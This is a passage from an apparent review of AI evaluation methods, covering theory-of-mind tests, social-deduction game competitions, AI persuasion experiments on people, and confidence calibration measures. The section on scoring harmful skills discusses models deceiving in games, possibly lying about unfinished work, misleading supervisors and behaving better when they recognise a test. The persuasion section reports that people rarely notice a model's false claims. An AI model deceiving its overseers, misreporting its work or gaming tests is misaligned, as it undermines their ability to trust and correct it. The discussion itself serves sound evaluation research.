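Almost all the models still failed two altered stories. In the first, a boy called Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and someone moves it to an aquarium. In the second, the flower is on a chest and someone moves it onto a suitcase, where it is still in plain view. In both cases, Adu should see where the flower is when he comes back. All the models failed the second story completely, and only GPT-5 earned any marks on the first. Claude described the second as "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning, so it seems to have recognised the familiar plot and missed the detail that changed the answer.

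De Haan and colleagues think that these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. That agrees with what Pi and colleagues found about transparent containers, but the evidence is weak. The test used only one story for each alteration and included no comparison with people. The new version of the second alteration also leaves out a sentence from Ullman's original in which the returning character looks around the room, so someone could reasonably answer that Adu will first look where he left the flower. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

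The 2025 results from Hyunwoo Kim and other researchers show an older failure more clearly. One of their tests used reworded stories about moved objects, with both false-belief questions and controls in which the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the controls. For o3-mini, more reasoning effort raised the false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% and lowered the control score from 65.5% to 28.5%, leaving the average at 64%. The extra reasoning made the model more likely to attribute mistakes to people, whether or not they had made any.

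This did not happen to o1, which improved on the controls from 37% to 49% with more reasoning effort while staying above 95% on false beliefs. But o3-mini's scores show why a test without controls can mislead, since someone who saw only its false-belief score would conclude that more reasoning had almost perfected its theory of mind.

The same 2025 results include scores on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of questions about a person looking for things at home. In a text-only version, o1 at its highest effort answered 95% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 59% of those about goals. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that is good at inferring what someone believes may therefore still be poor at inferring what they want.

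The full benchmark also includes video. A challenge at the ReLearn Workshop, part of a 2026 computer-vision conference, used the benchmark with a set of scenes in which several people interact. The organisers wrote that models remained far from human accuracy, but they published no scores with this claim. They also noted that the test questions are public, which makes future high scores harder to interpret.

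### Memory, surface cues or a model of other minds

A model could succeed on these tests by remembering the items, picking up surface cues, or tracking what each person knows and wants. Memory has the least support as a general explanation, because Kosinski's stories were new and GPT-4 did about as well on Strachan and colleagues' new items as on the published ones. Memory may still explain individual answers, as well as the performance of GPT-3.5, which did worse on the new faux pas stories than on the old ones.

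Surface cues are a better explanation of many results. *ToMBench* (2024) compares the problem to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. For a language model, such a cue may be a label or a person leaving the room. This would explain why GPT-3.5's performance collapsed when Kosinski added controls, why LLaMA2-70B's success on faux pas tests was misleading, and why o3-mini tends to answer that people are wrong.

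GPT-4's results are harder to explain by a single cue. It solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks with all their controls, and its faux pas answers changed with the evidence, but a model might combine many cues. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* by asking for tests that rule out learned associations as well as simple rules, and for the kind of converging evidence that animal researchers collect.

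Some evidence comes from inside the models. As a model processes a story, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple program to predict a character's belief from them. If the program succeeds on new stories, the numbers must contain information about that belief in some form. Kosinski cites work that accurately decoded other people's beliefs this way. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) also describes a study that used materials designed for single-neuron recordings in people and found evidence that models contain information about true and false beliefs.

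Decoding Sam's belief from the numbers inside a model does not show that the model uses that information to answer. The numbers might also record a cue that usually accompanies a false belief, such as someone leaving the room. Researchers can test this better by changing the numbers that seem to represent Sam's belief and checking whether the model's answers about Sam change while its answer about the bag's contents stays the same.

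The explanations also make different predictions about ways of seeing that no ordinary story contains. Suppose a visitor can see through cardboard but not through glass. She finds a cardboard box and a glass jar, both full of popcorn and labelled "chocolate". She should believe that the box contains popcorn and the jar contains chocolate. Memorised stories would not help a model here, and a model that relied on familiar cues would get both beliefs wrong because it would treat the contents of the box as hidden and those of the jar as visible.

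The test could then check whether the model uses its prediction of the visitor's belief. If the visitor is about to offer a snack to a friend who is allergic to popcorn, a helpful model should warn the visitor about the jar, since she already knows about the box. Testers would need to give the same stories to people, in case people found them confusing too. If a model succeeded on many such invented rules, and changing its internal record of what the visitor could see changed both its prediction and its warning, that would be strong evidence that the model keeps a usable record of what others know. A model that predicted the visitor's belief correctly but gave the wrong warning would have the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe.

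Ullman thinks people are right to judge minds by the process behind behaviour as well as by the behaviour itself, so he need not accept even perfect answers as proof of theory of mind. Evidence from inside the model can address that objection, which a higher score cannot do. He also warned that future models could learn from a complete published set of alterations, so testers would have to keep inventing new rules.

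## What games, negotiation and persuasion show about social ability

In live interaction, the other participants supply new situations, so testers do not have to keep inventing stories. If a buyer says he can't go above £200, the seller has to decide whether to believe him, and her reply affects what he offers next. She also has to act on what she infers about him, an ability Riemer and colleagues call functional theory of mind, while story questions test only the inference.

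*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), a test built on a party game with hidden roles, lists three advantages of having models play one another. Nobody has to label answers by hand, future training data cannot contaminate the test, and the test remains useful as models improve. The second claim is slightly overstated, since models can learn tactics from published games. A drawback of this approach is that an agent's score depends on which other models are playing.

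### The MindGames competition

In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted MindGames, a competition meant to test how well AI agents model beliefs, detect deception, coordinate under uncertainty and plan ahead (NeurIPS, *The MindGames Challenge*). The organisers received 944 agents from 76 teams and published their analysis as *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, May 2026). They also released the records of 29,571 games, including 4,264 from a final stage in which teams could no longer change their agents.

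| Game | How it works | Intended ability | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields, round after round | Predicting an opponent from past moves | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players chat, then each privately cooperates with or defects against each of the others | Building trust and detecting betrayal | 0% |
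| Codenames | In teams of two, one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words it refers to | Anticipating how a partner will understand a clue | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Two of six players are secretly mafia and kill at night, and everyone debates and votes by day | Deceiving others and seeing through deception | 50.3% |

The games differ in how much social ability they require. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each pair of players is scored separately. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The player with the highest total wins. A player who always defects can still lose if the other two cooperate with each other and defect against that player, because they each earn 4 points per round while the constant defector earns 2. An agent gains from talking another player into an alliance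 and from noticing when it has been left out of one.

Colonel Blotto players do not talk to each other. One team reported winning 78.4% of its Blotto games with a network of 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a thousandth the size of a small language model. Language models helped train this network but did not choose its moves. A high Blotto score is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands others.

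Practice and software also made a large difference. The team In2AI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the games. It finished ahead of agents built on the much more powerful GPT-5 in the contest that combined the three games other than Mafia. Chollet would say that the training had given the model skill at these games without making it more intelligent. The team Phoebus reported that GPT-5-mini won 15% of Secret Mafia games with minimal instructions and 70% when one copy of the model assessed the situation and another chose what to do.

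### How other players' mistakes raise a score

Agents often break the rules by accident. In Secret Mafia, an agent may vote for a dead player or write its vote in a format the game software cannot read. Two failures in a row at the voting stage count as a forfeit. *MINDGAMES* is inconsistent about what happens next. Under its rules, the player drops out and the others continue, but in its error tables, the game is over.

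Even if play continues, one forfeit can decide the game. The mafia win once there are at least as many of them as other players. Suppose the two mafia members kill one of the four villagers on the first night, leaving three. The next day, a villager forfeits after writing two unreadable votes. It is now two against two, so the mafia win without having to lie, gain anyone's trust or work out what anyone believed.

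The results of the best agent in the small-model division show how large this effect could be. It played 130 games in the final stage and forfeited 4, while another player forfeited in 61. If it had won all 61 of those games, lost the 4 it forfeited and won half of the remaining 65, which would take only average skill at Mafia, it would have won about 72% of its games, close to its actual win rate of 73.1%.

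The agent may still have had some social skill, because the assumption that every forfeit brought a win is doubtful. Other players forfeited in 46 of the third-ranked agent's 106 games, but it won only 49 in all. If every forfeit had given it a win, it would have won just 3 of its other 60 games, which is hard to believe. Some of the players who forfeited were probably on its own side. Other players' errors can therefore lower an agent's score as well as raise it, and the ranking reflects luck and reliability along with any skill at deception.

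Each of the top three agents in that division had only one game without errors, too few to rank them on error-free games alone. A few unreliable agents caused much of the problem. The fifth-ranked agent, for example, made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The organisers suggest that, in future competitions, a high rank mainly reflects surviving other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically do so before half the expected length. They also released a fixed set of fairly reliable opponents for testing new agents.

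The Prisoner's Dilemma results look much cleaner, with no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". An agent that wrote nonsense therefore appeared to be cooperating, and an opponent that defected against it collected 5 points. The organisers acknowledge the rule's effect on the error count, yet they still count these rankings among the easiest to interpret. They may be right, but the error count doesn't show how often agents gained points from opponents' invalid moves.

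### Werewolf and Concordia

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns, run Game Arena, a public series of contests between models. In February 2026 they added Werewolf, which is much like Secret Mafia. Villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and the game is played entirely in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that Werewolf tests communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, skills that an assistant would also need at work.

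Each model plays on both sides, and Kaggle ranks the models by an Equilibrium Rating. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in January 2026. According to Kelly, they could notice when a player's votes contradicted what that player had said, and use this to win over their teammates. The test is meant to detect this kind of behaviour, but Kelly's announcement gives no human scores, so the ranking compares the models only with each other.

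An overall rating can also hide a large difference between an agent's skill at lying and its skill at detecting lies. In MindGames, one team's agent won between 88% and 96% of its games as mafia in every version the team tried. As a villager, it won 16% at first and 60% after improvements. Part of the gap arises because the mafia know who their partners are, while the villagers know almost nothing. Even so, anyone choosing a model to detect fraud would want to see the villager score separately.

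Most negotiations are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two flatmates may both want to rent a flat, but each wants the larger bedroom. The Concordia contest tested agents in a range of mixed-motive situations. *MINDGAMES* reports that the contest rated agents with TrueSkill, which MindGames also used. TrueSkill changes an agent's rating more after a surprising result than after an expected one.

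Rating agents by results avoids having to judge how tactful or perceptive they were, but a result may not show how an agent achieved it. A flatmate who gets the larger room by wearing the other one down scores the same as one who gets it by offering to pay more rent. Repeated contests between the same agents can reveal the difference, because an agent that was worn down may refuse to cooperate the next time.

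### When another model is the judge

Many social situations, such as comforting a friend who has lost her job, have no winner or score. Testers can ask people to judge the replies, which is slow and expensive, or ask another language model.

Phoebus used a language model as a judge in its own test, which consisted of 13 scenes from Mafia. Half of an agent's score came from identifying the players' roles correctly, and the other half came from the judge's rating, from 0 to 5, of how sound the agent's reasoning was. An agent that identified every role and got 3 out of 5 for its reasoning would score 0.8 out of 1. An agent that got full marks for its reasoning but identified only 60% of the roles would get the same score, even though the first agent would be far more useful to its teammates.

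A judge that grades logic can also miss what matters to other players. Phoebus concluded that a perfectly logical deduction fails to persuade if the agent's tone is robotic or socially inappropriate. The team learned this by playing against other agents, which could ignore or vote out an agent they found unconvincing. A judge reading a transcript has no stake in the game and may approve a message that would have annoyed every player.

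A model judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. If both learned from similar text that a long expression of sympathy is the right response to bad news, the judge will give that response high marks even if the grieving person wanted help with a form. Testers can check for this by comparing the judge's marks with the reactions of the people involved. But the players in MindGames and Werewolf were also models, so their reactions may not show what would persuade a person.

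### Persuasion tested on people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured effects on people directly, through four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They released the preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

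| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No special selection or preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers | Top performers in a persuasion tournament, with about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
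| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, with a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All but the first group competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead over the debaters from 6.0 to 4.1 points, comparing each group with the AI in the same experiment. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

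The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is stronger evidence than a model judge's opinion because participants gave up real money, though at most £1 each.

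These large advantages may have little to do with understanding people. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points), and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

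Across the groups and AI versions in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This is a correlation across only 13 conditions, but it agrees with the result for the slowed-down AI. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. A person who cannot match that amount because they cannot type 294 words in a second is not showing a lack of social skill.

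Still, the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, so its persuasion did not depend entirely on speed. Longer conversations helped it somewhat. It averaged 6.4 exchanges to the coached debaters' 4.7, and so wrote about a quarter more words in total. It is also unclear from this result whether the AI tailored its arguments to each person. Researchers could test this by giving each participant either the arguments the AI had chosen for them or those it had chosen for someone else.

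The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser on a doorstep might do better. The effects faded over time. Among the people who answered the follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

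Participants were poor judges of honesty. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues think these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. It is therefore safer to measure what people do and check the facts separately than to rely on their judgments.

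### Scoring skills that can do harm

In the ten-faculty framework, Burnell and colleagues count both persuasion and deception as part of social cognition, though they recognise that either can do harm. They define deception as misleading people about one's intentions or actions to reach a goal. A system could therefore rank higher relative to humans by becoming a better liar, and they do not say how to account for this in a profile.

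A test of social cognition could reasonably include deception, since deceiving others is a human social ability and an assistant has to understand deception to warn someone about a fraudulent email. But an assistant can be good at recognising lies without being good at telling them. Testers could count lie detection towards the social cognition score and report the ability to deceive separately, so that a developer trying to raise the main score would have no reason to train a model to lie.

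A low deception score is also ambiguous, because a model may be able to lie but decline to. Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright even when playing mafia, a role in which lying is part of the game. The organisers attribute this to training on human feedback, which favours truthful answers. Making a model more honest might therefore lower its social cognition score without affecting its understanding of other people.

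Measuring what a model can do requires a different test from measuring what it tends to do. To measure its ability to deceive, testers can ask it to deceive players who have agreed to a game of deception, and try several sets of instructions to get its best performance. To measure its tendency to deceive, they can give it ordinary work in which a lie would be convenient but nobody has asked for one, such as reporting on a task it failed to finish. A model that lies very well in the game might always admit to unfinished work, while one that lies badly might still lie about it, so the model with the lower deception score could be the less honest at work. Testers also need to consider that a model may behave better than usual if it recognises the test.

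Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade, so their results are evidence of ability, not evidence that assistants try to change people's political views without being asked. This is only partly reassuring, because a campaign or a fraudster can give the same instruction. Developers therefore need to know what a model will do when anyone instructs it to persuade, as well as how it behaves by default.

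A high score for persuasion or deception should lead a developer to investigate further before release. For persuasion, the developer should check how accurate the model's claims are when it argues for something, since the listener probably won't notice the false ones, and decide which requests to persuade the model should refuse. For deception, the developer should first check whether the model ever misleads its own users or supervisors. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have good evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

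## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found in their persuasion experiments that people are poor at telling which of an AI system's claims are false. A system that marked its own doubtful claims would spare them much of that work. To measure how well a model does this, testers need to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right.

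### Three measures and two models

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer, while the second assigns 90% to its correct answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

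ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

For both of these measures, 0 is the best possible result.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a tester picks one right and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

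AUC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. (The curve in the name plots the share of right answers above each confidence level against the share of wrong answers above it.)

| Measure | Always claims 70% | Claims 90% when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.115 |
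| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user of the second model could find every mistake by checking the 30 answers marked 60%. Cacioli (2026) uses a similar pair in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* to argue that ECE can give the less useful model the better score.

The second model's fault is also easier to repair, because anyone who noticed the pattern could read 90% as "right" and 60% as "wrong", at least for similar questions. Relabelling would not make the first model's confidence informative.

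The Brier score depends on both calibration and sensitivity, so it doesn't always favour the model whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe someone who claims 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person's AUC would be 1, but with 70 of 100 answers right, their Brier score would be 0.294, worse than that of an equally accurate model that always claims 70%.

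ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all the second model's answers went into a single group, its average confidence would be 81% and its accuracy 70%, so its ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. ECE figures from studies that group answers differently are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Why a better performer can look more self-aware

AUC has a different weakness. It tends to rise when a model gets better at the task, even if the model's self-assessment does not improve.

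Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences come from speech or from writing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats the model's evidence as a position on a line. Written sentences tend to fall further to the right than spoken ones, but with random variation, so the two groups overlap. The model answers "written" whenever the evidence falls to the right of some cut-off. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

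d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of written sentences that the model correctly labels as written, and F is the share of spoken sentences that it wrongly labels as written. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2.

A sensible model would be more confident when the evidence is further from the cut-off. As d′ grows, the right answers move away from the cut-off while the mistakes stay close to it, so confidence separates them better. If the cut-off is midway between the two groups, a model that makes perfect use of its evidence has an AUC of 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% of answers right) and 0.90 when d′ is 3 (93% right). Comparing only the AUCs would therefore wrongly suggest that the model with the higher d′ is better at judging whether its answers are right.

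In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau proposed a correction based on meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the collected confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, or how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings are as informative as the evidence allows.

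Servajean and Servajean applied this method to three models on three tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models had to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model and task | d′ | AUC | Meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
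| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
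| Mistral-Medium-2508, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

As the tasks got harder for DeepSeek, its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.57, but its ratio hardly changed. DeepSeek was therefore using about the same fraction of the evidence throughout, so the lower AUC doesn't show a collapse in self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUC than Mistral on the second, but a lower ratio.

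Task difficulty may not explain the whole fall in AUC. The models used the full confidence scale only on the first task, and a model that gives most of its answers the same rating produces many ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5.

Meta-d′ assumes that the task has two possible answers, that the evidence for each follows a bell curve (usually with the same spread), and that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. Someone who learns more after answering breaks the last assumption and can have a meta-d′/d′ ratio above 1. A language model could also break it by reasoning further after answering and before stating its confidence. Servajean and Servajean cite recent findings that the ratio depends somewhat on task performance and on a general tendency to be confident. Even for people, it is unclear how to define and measure metacognitive efficiency, according to *The confidence-noise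 confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*.

The most serious problem is that people usually ask language models open-ended questions, such as "Who painted this?", which have no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. Cacioli shows that if a tester treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of results, which forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1. He made this mistake in an earlier version of his study.

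He replaced the ratio with a measure that works for any kind of question:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example with 100 questions, the model that always claims 70% scores 0 and the other scores 1.

Cacioli tested four small open models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found scores between 0.15 and 0.30. The most accurate model had the least informative confidence. With only four models, this could easily be chance, and on a second set of questions accuracy and informativeness were unrelated.

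Cacioli's results also show how much these measures depend on correct marking, since a confident right answer marked as wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. The program that marked the answers often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of the answers that human markers judged right for one model, but only 26% for another. When Cacioli corrected this, the Mistral model's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative.

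### Ways of obtaining a confidence

These measures all need a number for confidence, and the way a tester obtains it can affect the result.

A language model produces text one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability. Testers can estimate the model's confidence in an answer by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This gives a finely graded score without asking the model how confident it is, but the score partly measures how predictable the wording is. A model may be certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra and still give a low probability to the word "Canberra", because its answer could have started with "The capital". Many companies also don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

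A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and gives users something they can read, but models tend to pick round numbers. According to Cacioli, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that over 78% of answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three numbers. A model that uses only three values cannot express small differences in confidence. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play also raises the worry that the percentage may be only a phrase that often follows that kind of answer.

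A third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing have to be counted as agreeing. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest this method for spotting made-up statements. It is slower and more expensive, and it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, such as the common human misconceptions mentioned in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

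Testers can also infer a model's confidence from its choices, such as whether it takes a bet or declines to answer. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, an entrant in Google DeepMind's competition for new tests, compares this to how economists infer what shoppers want from what they buy. But a bet reveals confidence only if the model interprets the odds correctly and bets to maximize its average winnings, regardless of risk. A model might refuse a bet because it avoids risk rather than because it has low confidence.

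### Confidence before and after further training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gave early evidence that language models carry useful information about their own accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites it among work showing that researchers can predict whether a model is right both by asking it questions and by examining the numbers inside it.

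A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing preferred responses. Before this stage, when GPT-4 had learned only to predict text, the probabilities it gave to the options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions matched how often each option was right. Afterward, they matched much less well.

Kalai and colleagues explain why the first stage of training tends to produce good calibration. This stage penalises a model more the lower the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model gave 90% to a kind of continuation that occurred only 70% of the time, a lower probability would reduce its total penalty, so training pushes the probability down. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily do this, because rewarding the preferred answer can push its probability towards 100% however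 doubtful the answer is.

This loss of calibration concerns token probabilities, and the effect on stated percentages may be different. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which models trained this way often gave better-calibrated confidence in words than in token probabilities. A model that scores poorly on calibration for one kind of confidence may still have useful confidence of another kind.

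### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions that experts wrote to test AI systems. Testers ask each model for its confidence as well as its answer. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results that Scale AI published in February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
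| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

All of these models were badly overconfident. The more accurate ones had smaller calibration errors, but this is weak evidence that they were better at judging their own answers. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer, with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, would have an error of about 84 points at Llama's accuracy and 44 at Gemini's. Claude and GPT-5 Pro had slightly smaller errors than such a model would have at their accuracy, and Gemini had a slightly larger one.

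The results may also make models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use. Even a model that is usually right when it reports 90% confidence will often be wrong at that confidence level on a set of exceptionally hard questions. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong answers, and the benchmark's team partly confirmed this. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page later listed an accuracy of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, so the February figures no longer describe the strongest models.

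### When it pays to answer

A model's confidence is useful to the model itself if it can decide when not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering pays only if this is more than 0. Rearranging gives the rule

p > c / (1 + c)

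If the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 80% for a 4-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should answer even when it is guessing wildly.

Applying the rule to the two models from the earlier example shows why calibration and sensitivity both matter. When a wrong answer loses 4 points, the model whose confidence is always 70% should never answer, so it scores 0. The other model answers the 70 questions on which its confidence is 90%, skips the rest, and scores 70. When a wrong answer loses only 1 point, 60% confidence is enough to answer, so both models answer everything and score 70 − 30 = 40. The second model's confidence still separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, but it scores no higher than the first because it is 60% confident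 in answers that are all wrong.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducting 4 points for each wrong answer. The researchers did not tell the systems about the penalty because they wanted to measure how readily each one abstains by default. A low score may reflect poor self-knowledge, or it may mean that the developer would have set the confidence threshold for answering below the 80% that this penalty implies.

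Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for wrong answers on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other sets. The highest penalty was 100 points, at which a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even when the researchers explicitly told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to count. The next table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with scores adjusted for the size of the penalty.

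| Model | Average stated confidence | Brier score | Score for the model's own decisions | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.485 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.516 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.332 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 0.424 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.683 | −0.842 | −0.185 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often had useful information about their uncertainty but did not act on it. The rule helped all ten models, but they all still scored below 0, the score a model would get by never answering. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from answering fewer questions, and these results do not show that the models could tell which questions were worth answering. The Brier scores were also poor. A model that got 6% of the questions right, about as many as Llama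 did in Scale AI's test, would get a Brier score of 0.06 by claiming 0% confidence every time.

Other models do respond to a stated penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The instructions stated the credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for mistakes. The models abstained more as the credit rose from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%. But they did not abstain enough, and at the two highest levels all four would have scored better by never answering.

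The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, so it is hard to tell why only one found a clear response. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper models. Servajean and Servajean also found that models differed when told that one kind of mistake was risky. GPT-5 became more cautious about that mistake in all three tasks, while DeepSeek and Mistral generally responded less and sometimes not at all.

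### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues blame much of models' overconfidence on how researchers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model can only gain by guessing. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers try to do well on these benchmarks, so they end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

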